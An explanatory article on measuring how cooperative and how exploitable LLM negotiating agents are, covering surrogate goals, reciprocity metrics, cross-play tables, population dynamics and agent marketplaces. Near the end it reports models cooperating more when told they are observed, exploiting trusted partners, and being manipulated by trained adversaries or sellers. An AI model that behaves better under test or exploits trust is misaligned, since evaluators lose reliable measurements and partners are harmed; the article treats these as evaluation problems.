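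Protection from harm may also tempt Bob to bargain harder. If a failed negotiation no longer hurts him, he might have his agent demand more or refuse more often, and Alice would then be better off ignoring the surrogate goal. In its 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk treats the exact assurance the other side needs as an open question. One candidate is a requirement that an agent make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that can read each other's programs. It gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, but these include assumptions about how agents expect non-participants to behave.

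### Compared with refusing every threat

A surrogate goal doesn't reduce what Bob hands over. An agent that always gives in still loses $2,000 to the ten threateners, and the money may make them more powerful. A policy of refusing prevents most of these losses if threateners know about it and believe it. For small threats, like the ads in the example, refusing is the better policy.

Refusing to give in to threats is riskier when the threatened harm is very large, because a single threatener who doesn't believe the agent will refuse can cause a disaster. Threateners may also commit themselves in advance. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done, which makes conflict unavoidable. Baumann adds that a refusal policy makes threateners worse off, so they may punish agents for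 adopting it. A surrogate goal gives them no such reason, because it doesn't make them worse off.

An agent that refuses every threat also has to recognize threats, and the line between a threat and ordinary bargaining is blurred. The standard prompt in Oesterheld and colleagues' experiment gives several examples of effective threats, including an employee who will take inside knowledge to a competitor unless given a raise, and a competitor who will open a shop nearby unless given a discount. An agent that refused all such demands would turn down some deals that benefit its user. The three-step method has an easier task because it only has to recognize threats to burn money.

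Bob can combine refusing threats with adopting a surrogate goal. If his agent refuses everything and the one remaining threatener burns her money instead of running ads, his loss falls from $500 to nothing. But an agent that never gives in offers her no reason to choose the harmless threat, and a threatener who wants to punish Bob will choose the ads. Baumann therefore suggests adopting the surrogate goal before any tougher policy, so that threats meant to punish the tougher policy also target the surrogate.

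## Measuring cooperativeness and exploitability together

A developer who trains an agent with any of these methods needs to know whether it cooperates with cooperative partners and how much it loses to uncooperative ones. A single cooperation rate doesn't measure either. Suppose three agents play partners who cooperate half the time. One flips a coin, one copies its partner's last move, and one does the opposite. All three cooperate in half of their rounds, but only the agent that copies gives its partner a reason to cooperate, and the one that does the opposite rewards defection.

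### Splitting the cooperation rate

The simplest improvement is to measure the cooperation rate separately after the partner cooperates and after it defects. The difference between the two rates is the reciprocity r from earlier sections. With the payoffs in the running example, a patient selfish partner does best by cooperating if r exceeds 1/3.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured both rates for 25 models in repeated games, mostly of ten rounds, and sorted the models into four types:

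| Type | Example | After cooperation | After defection | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

A reciprocator's overall cooperation rate mostly reflects who its partners were. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of rounds overall, the highest rate of any model, but its two conditional rates imply that it would cooperate 49% of the time with partners who cooperate half the time, and less than 5% of the time with partners who always defect.

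The rate at which an agent cooperates after a defection doesn't clearly separate strict reciprocators from grudge-holders. Most of the strict reciprocators cooperated after 4–9% of defections and the grudge-holders after fewer than 3%, yet Affonso classifies GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator at 1.5%. These rates also can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because both defect right after a defection. The two strategies differ once the partner resumes cooperating, so a better test is to pair the agent with a scripted partner that defects once and then cooperates, and count the rounds until the agent cooperates again.

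Averages over a whole game also don't show how a model behaves in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than half the time through round 9, then never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, when a selfish partner can defect without risk of punishment. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that they didn't reason backward from the end. The newest models played only scripted opponents, and played each game just once against each opponent, so their exact figures are uncertain.

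In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the whole strategy instead. They generated games played by four textbook strategies, with and without 5% random errors, and trained classifiers to recognize each strategy from its moves. They then applied the best classifier to games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The inferred strategies sometimes differed as much between English and Vietnamese prompts as between models.

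A classifier can recognize only the strategies it was trained on, so Huynh and colleagues set aside the cases it classified with low confidence. To distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, it also needs games in which somebody defects.

### Generous and extortionate partners

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested whether models can tell an extortioner from a generous partner. They had five small open models play against strategies of Press and Dyson's kind. Two of the opponents were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning that they bear most of the loss when the players fall short of full cooperation. Each game lasted 30 rounds. Jung and colleagues calculated two differences between cooperation rates:

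$$\Delta_{reg}=\hat p_C(\text{generous})-\hat p_C(\text{extortionate})$$
$$\rho_{drop}=\hat p_C(CC)-\hat p_C(CD)$$

Δ compares how often the agent cooperates with the two kinds of partner. ρ compares how often it cooperates after mutual cooperation and after the partner exploited it. The agent had cooperated in both cases, so only the partner's move differs.

| Models | Δ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models, average | +0.29 | +0.49 |
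| Two instruction-tuned models, average | −0.03 | −0.07 |

The instruction-tuned models hardly distinguished between the partners. Llama-3.1-8B had a ρ of −0.28, so it cooperated more after a partner exploited it than after mutual cooperation. On the first measure, the reasoning models varied widely, from 0.53 for Qwen3-8B to 0.02 for Olmo-3-7B.

Qwen3-8B often defected after calculating the expected payoff of a single round. When Jung and colleagues added one sentence to its prompt, a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, its Δ rose to 0.80, mostly because it kept cooperating with generous partners. The same sentence didn't help Llama. A low score can therefore mean that a model misjudged the task, so a simple prompt change is worth trying before any training.

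Both measures need to be reported with the plain cooperation rate, because an unconditional cooperator and a constant defector both have a Δ near zero. A high Δ also doesn't mean high earnings. The reasoning models that withdrew cooperation from extortioners earned close to the mutual-defection payoff, and the extortioners never offered better terms in response.

### Cross-play tables and trained adversaries

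A cross-play table records what each agent scores with every other. Here are the 20-round totals from the first section, with the row player's score in each cell:

| | Tit-for-tat | Unconditional cooperator | Constant defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 60 | 60 | 19 | 46.3 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40.0 |
| **Constant defector** | 23 | 80 | 20 | 41.0 |

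An agent's row shows what it earns, and its column shows what others earn from it. The 80 in the unconditional cooperator's column shows that it can be exploited, which can't be seen from its own results with the two cooperative partners.

The averages depend heavily on which agents take part. If a second copy of the unconditional cooperator joins, the constant defector's average rises to 50.75 and tit-for-tat's to 49.75, so the defector wins even though no agent has changed its behavior. A benchmark that includes several models fine-tuned from the same generous base would have this problem.

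A table also contains only the opponents someone thought to include. Training an adversary against the frozen agent can find others. For example, Piche and colleagues' selfish opponent learned to mislead GPT-OSS-120B. Exploitability is then measured by how much the adversary gains, or the agent loses, relative to mutual cooperation. A successful attack proves that the agent is exploitable, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak, so a developer should report the search method and computing time with the result.

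In a zero-sum game, the opponent that gains the most also does the most damage, so exploitability is a single number. When interests partly overlap, it depends on whether the adversary is trying to maximize its own payoff or minimize the agent's. A selfish adversary learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat, which then earns 3 points a round, while a spiteful one defects throughout and leaves tit-for-tat with about 1. The threateners in the previous section act like spiteful opponents when they carry out a threat, and an adversary trained only on its own game payoff might never discover that tactic. Such games have no agreed worst case, so calling an agent "robust" means little unless the adversary's goal is stated.

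### What forgiveness costs

Real agents make mistakes when, for example, a message arrives late or a model misreads an offer. Suppose each move has a 5% chance of going wrong, so that an agent defects when it meant to cooperate or the reverse. Two strict tit-for-tat players then echo each other's mistakes, and in the long run each cooperates only half the time. Each earns 1 + 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 points a round by the earlier formula for average scores. Against a constant defector that never makes mistakes, a strict tit-for-tat player cooperates only by mistake and earns 0.95 points a round.

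Now let the agent forgive a third of defections. After a defection it cooperates with probability 1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.35, and after cooperation with probability 0.95. If two such agents each cooperate at rate x, then

$$x = 0.95\,x + 0.35\,(1-x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = 0.875$$

and each earns 1 + 2 × 0.875 = 2.75. Against the constant defector, the agent earns 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Forgiveness therefore gains 0.75 with its own kind and loses 0.30 against a defector. If a share d of partners are defectors and the rest are copies, it pays as long as

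$$0.75\,(1-d) > 0.30\,d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d < 0.71$$

To compare more agents, plot each as a point, with its score among copies of itself on the horizontal axis and its score against a defector on the vertical one. An agent that is both lower and further left than another can be discarded. The next table gives the two coordinates, then the average score when 10%, 50% or 90% of partners are defectors:

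| Agent | Own kind | Defector | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector, with slips | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Strict tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.48 | **1.06** |
| Forgives one in nine | 2.50 | 0.85 | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.02 |
| Forgives one in three | 2.75 | 0.65 | 2.54 | **1.70** | 0.86 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2.90 | 0.05 | **2.62** | 1.48 | 0.34 |

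The best agent depends on the population, so no point on the plot is best in general. A population with a share d of defectors corresponds to a set of parallel lines with slope −(1 − d)/d, and the best agent is the one that touches the highest line. An agent that forgives one defection in nine gains half a point with copies and loses only a tenth of a point against defectors, compared with the strict agent. When defectors make up 71% of the population, the strict agent ties with the one that forgives a third of defections, and the agent that forgives one in nine beats both.

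The unconditional cooperator's win at 10% assumes that partners never learn. With these error rates, an agent that forgives a share f of defections has a reciprocity of 0.9(1 − f), which falls below 1/3 once f passes about 63%. Beyond that point, selfish partners who learn will switch to defecting, and the agent will no longer face the population in which it did well. Training a selfish adversary would reveal this problem, which the two coordinates alone don't show.

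The 71% threshold also assumes that all the reciprocators change together, as they might if one developer supplied them. A user choosing alone has less reason to pick a forgiving agent. Among partners that forgive a third of defections, a strict agent earns 2.68, only 0.07 less than a forgiving one, so a user does better with a strict agent once defectors exceed about 18% of partners. Between 18% and 71%, users face a social dilemma, because each gains by switching to a strict agent but all are worse off if everyone switches.

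### Letting the population change

Replicator dynamics drops the assumption of a fixed population. Each type's share x grows or shrinks in proportion to its average score f, relative to the population's average:

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

With the scores above, forgiving agents spread among constant defectors only if they start as more than a third of the population. Strict tit-for-tat needs only 6%, because defectors gain so little from it. But once the defectors are gone, forgiving agents outscore strict ones against both types of agent and replace them. An evaluator would therefore choose strict agents if the test were run at the start, and forgiving agents if it were run at the end.

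The simulated selection in *CoopEval* started from equal shares and ran for 1,000 steps. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B scored second best in the starting population and second worst in the final one. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that in games with partly shared interests, an agent's performance can only be measured relative to a population. However, the method can miss exploitability because it never introduces new types. Once the defectors have died out, unconditional cooperators score as well as reciprocators, so a population can end up full of agents that a new defector could exploit.

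*Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a score that extra copies of an agent can't distort. The score is defined using a hypothetical coordinator who draws a combination of agents at random and recommends one to each user. The scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no user expects to gain by ignoring the recommendation and always using one particular agent. Among such schemes, the method picks one that makes the largest expected gain from switching as low as possible. An agent's rating is the expected gain from switching to it, which is never above zero.

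In the 20-round example, tit-for-tat and the constant defector tie at about −1, and the unconditional cooperator gets −19.5, however many copies of it take part. The tie arises because mutual defection is also an equilibrium of this game, and tit-for-tat does slightly worse than constant defection when everyone else defects. A self-interested user can use the rating to rule out agents, but not to find the ones that would make everyone better off.

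### Strategies that models write themselves

Testing large populations is expensive when every move requires a model call. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, avoided this by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. For each style of prompt, each model described 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o turned into Python programs. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds, earning 5 points each time they defected against a cooperator.

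With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive programs averaged 2.09 points a round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55. But two cooperative programs playing each other earned 3.00 each, so the aggressive programs lost the tournament despite outscoring their cooperative opponents, as happened in Axelrod's tournaments. Against an aggressive opponent, aggressive programs did better than cooperative ones, scoring 1.81 points compared with 1.55.

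Willis and colleagues used a Moran process to see which attitude would spread. Twelve players meet each other, then a copy of one replaces another chosen at random. Higher scorers are more likely to be copied. This repeats until only one attitude is left. An attitude with no advantage takes over in a fraction of runs equal to its starting share of the population. GPT-4o's aggressive players took over in 14% of runs when they started as a third of the population, and in 66% when they started as two-thirds.

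Random errors in 10% of moves usually helped the aggressive players, probably because a deliberate defection could then pass for a mistake. Asking the models to criticize and rewrite their strategies also helped the aggressive players. GPT-4o's aggressive programs earned 2.57 against cooperative ones with this rewriting, compared with 2.09 without it.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Starting from equal shares of the population, aggressive players took over in 2–27% of runs without errors in moves and 14–40% of runs with them, depending on the model and the prompt. When they started as two-thirds of the population and errors were possible, they took over in 52–77% of runs. Each model's results come from a single set of programs, so another set might give different figures.

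Zúñiga Bolívar also divided the aggressive programs' average score by the cooperative programs' average. Rewriting raised this ratio closer to 1 in all four models, which Zúñiga Bolívar takes as a warning that self-criticism makes aggression more viable. But the ratio can also rise because the "aggressive" programs have become milder. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o's rewritten aggressive programs cooperated more, and their cooperative opponents' score rose from 1.55 to 2.53. Milder strategies can be distinguished from better exploitation only by checking the cooperative opponents' scores.

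The outlook is much worse in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three group games under either selfish or collective instructions. In a simulated population of 512 users, people tended to copy the model and instructions of better-paid peers. The table shows the group's eventual payoff, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best:

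| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk (all benefit if half contribute) | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

A group of four is sometimes all cooperators by chance, and its members then do so well that others copy them. This hardly ever happens in a group of 64. Players also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't punish a particular defector as they could in a two-player game. The payoffs changed along with group size. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64, so the temptation to defect was also stronger in larger groups.

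A useful test for developers, from the same study, is to mix a model's collective and selfish strategies in different proportions and plot the group's payoff. In the public goods game, the payoffs of Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%, whereas Gemini groups did fairly well even with only selfish strategies. For the shared resource, Gemini groups did well at size four, but at size 64 even an all-collective group got only half of the possible payoff, so testing at only one group size would have given the wrong impression of Gemini.

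### Why a score may not carry over

Models are already familiar with these games. When Willis, Du and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as situations such as trade talks, the models still answered with textbook game theory. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is so common in their training data. So a model that plays tit-for-tat in a recognizable game may not treat a late invoice as a defection.

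Wording can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when given a plain version of a strategic persona, and in 23.0% when given a more descriptive version of the same persona. Changing the format moved Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate by up to 78 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V3.2's by only 8.

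Against scripted opponents, the same change of persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average. When two copies play each other, each reacts to the other's changed behavior, so a small initial difference can grow. Tests against scripts can therefore make a model look more stable than it will be among other models. Ye and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the set-up. For a cooperation score, that means reporting a range over several wordings.

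The stated objective matters just as much, as several earlier experiments showed. In the 2026 study of large groups, GPT-5.4 Mini's public goods strategies cooperated 67% of the time under collective instructions and 9% under selfish ones, averaged over every possible history of a short game. Developers should test with the instructions users are likely to give.

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in use. The closest evidence comes from one-round games in which Jung and colleagues told models either that future partners would see their choice or that it was anonymous. When told their choice would be seen, reasoning models cooperated 12 percentage points more and instruction-tuned models 4 points more. In the anonymous games, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the best possible reputation than against those with a slightly lower one,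 which looks like exploiting trust. The models may not have believed that their choices were anonymous, so the true effect could be larger.

Scores also go out of date quickly. In Affonso's data, cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over four generations, while among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. A firm that upgrades its negotiating agent needs to retest it.

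### Agents that trade in ordinary language

Cooperation in a matrix game may reveal little about how an agent bargains. Affonso found almost no relation between models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the share they demanded when dividing a sum, although the Claude models were highly cooperative and made fairly modest demands. Trials in simulated and real markets are a more direct test, and they have exposed weaknesses that don't involve defection.

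In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), assistant agents shop on behalf of consumers and service agents sell on behalf of businesses. According to the announcement, the researchers simulated a whole market because real markets have many agents searching, communicating and trading at once, which tests with one or two agents can't capture.

The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search system worked perfectly, but results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. A seller can exploit this by answering first, without lying or breaking a promise. Favoring the first offer is neither generous nor selfish, so none of the cooperation measures would detect the buyer's loss. The surrounding software might prevent much of this loss by blocking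 any purchase until several offers have arrived, as a similar block on checkout helped in Paliskara and colleagues' group bookings.

The researchers also had sellers try to manipulate the buyers' agents. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Magentic Marketplace Is Shaping the Future of Agentic Digital Markets*, only a few models, including Claude Sonnet 4, consistently resisted every method. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may resist better.

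For *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ads market for employees in its San Francisco office, with Claude agents representing both buyers and sellers of real goods. One question was whether stronger models would get better deals. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports four runs of the market, two with only Claude Opus 4.5 agents and two that mixed them with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

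In the mixed runs, users with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than users with a Haiku agent. Opus agents also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average. Comparing prices for the same item is a good way to measure the disadvantage of having a weaker agent, because it separates the agent's skill from the value of the goods. However, the agents all came from one developer, and the participants were colleagues at one company trading for small sums. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder.

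The weaker agents in this market lost because they were worse at haggling, not because they kept cooperating with a defector, so retaliation wouldn't have helped them. A full assessment of a trading agent therefore has to cover skill and resistance to manipulation as well as reciprocity.

The two-axis plot still works with different axes. A developer could run the same buyers and goods twice, once with honest sellers and once with sellers trained to take advantage of the agent, and record the share of the best attainable value that the user receives each time. With the honest-seller share on the horizontal axis and the manipulative-seller share on the vertical, an agent that secures 90% from honest sellers and 30% from manipulative ones would fall near the lower right corner, as the unconditional cooperator does.
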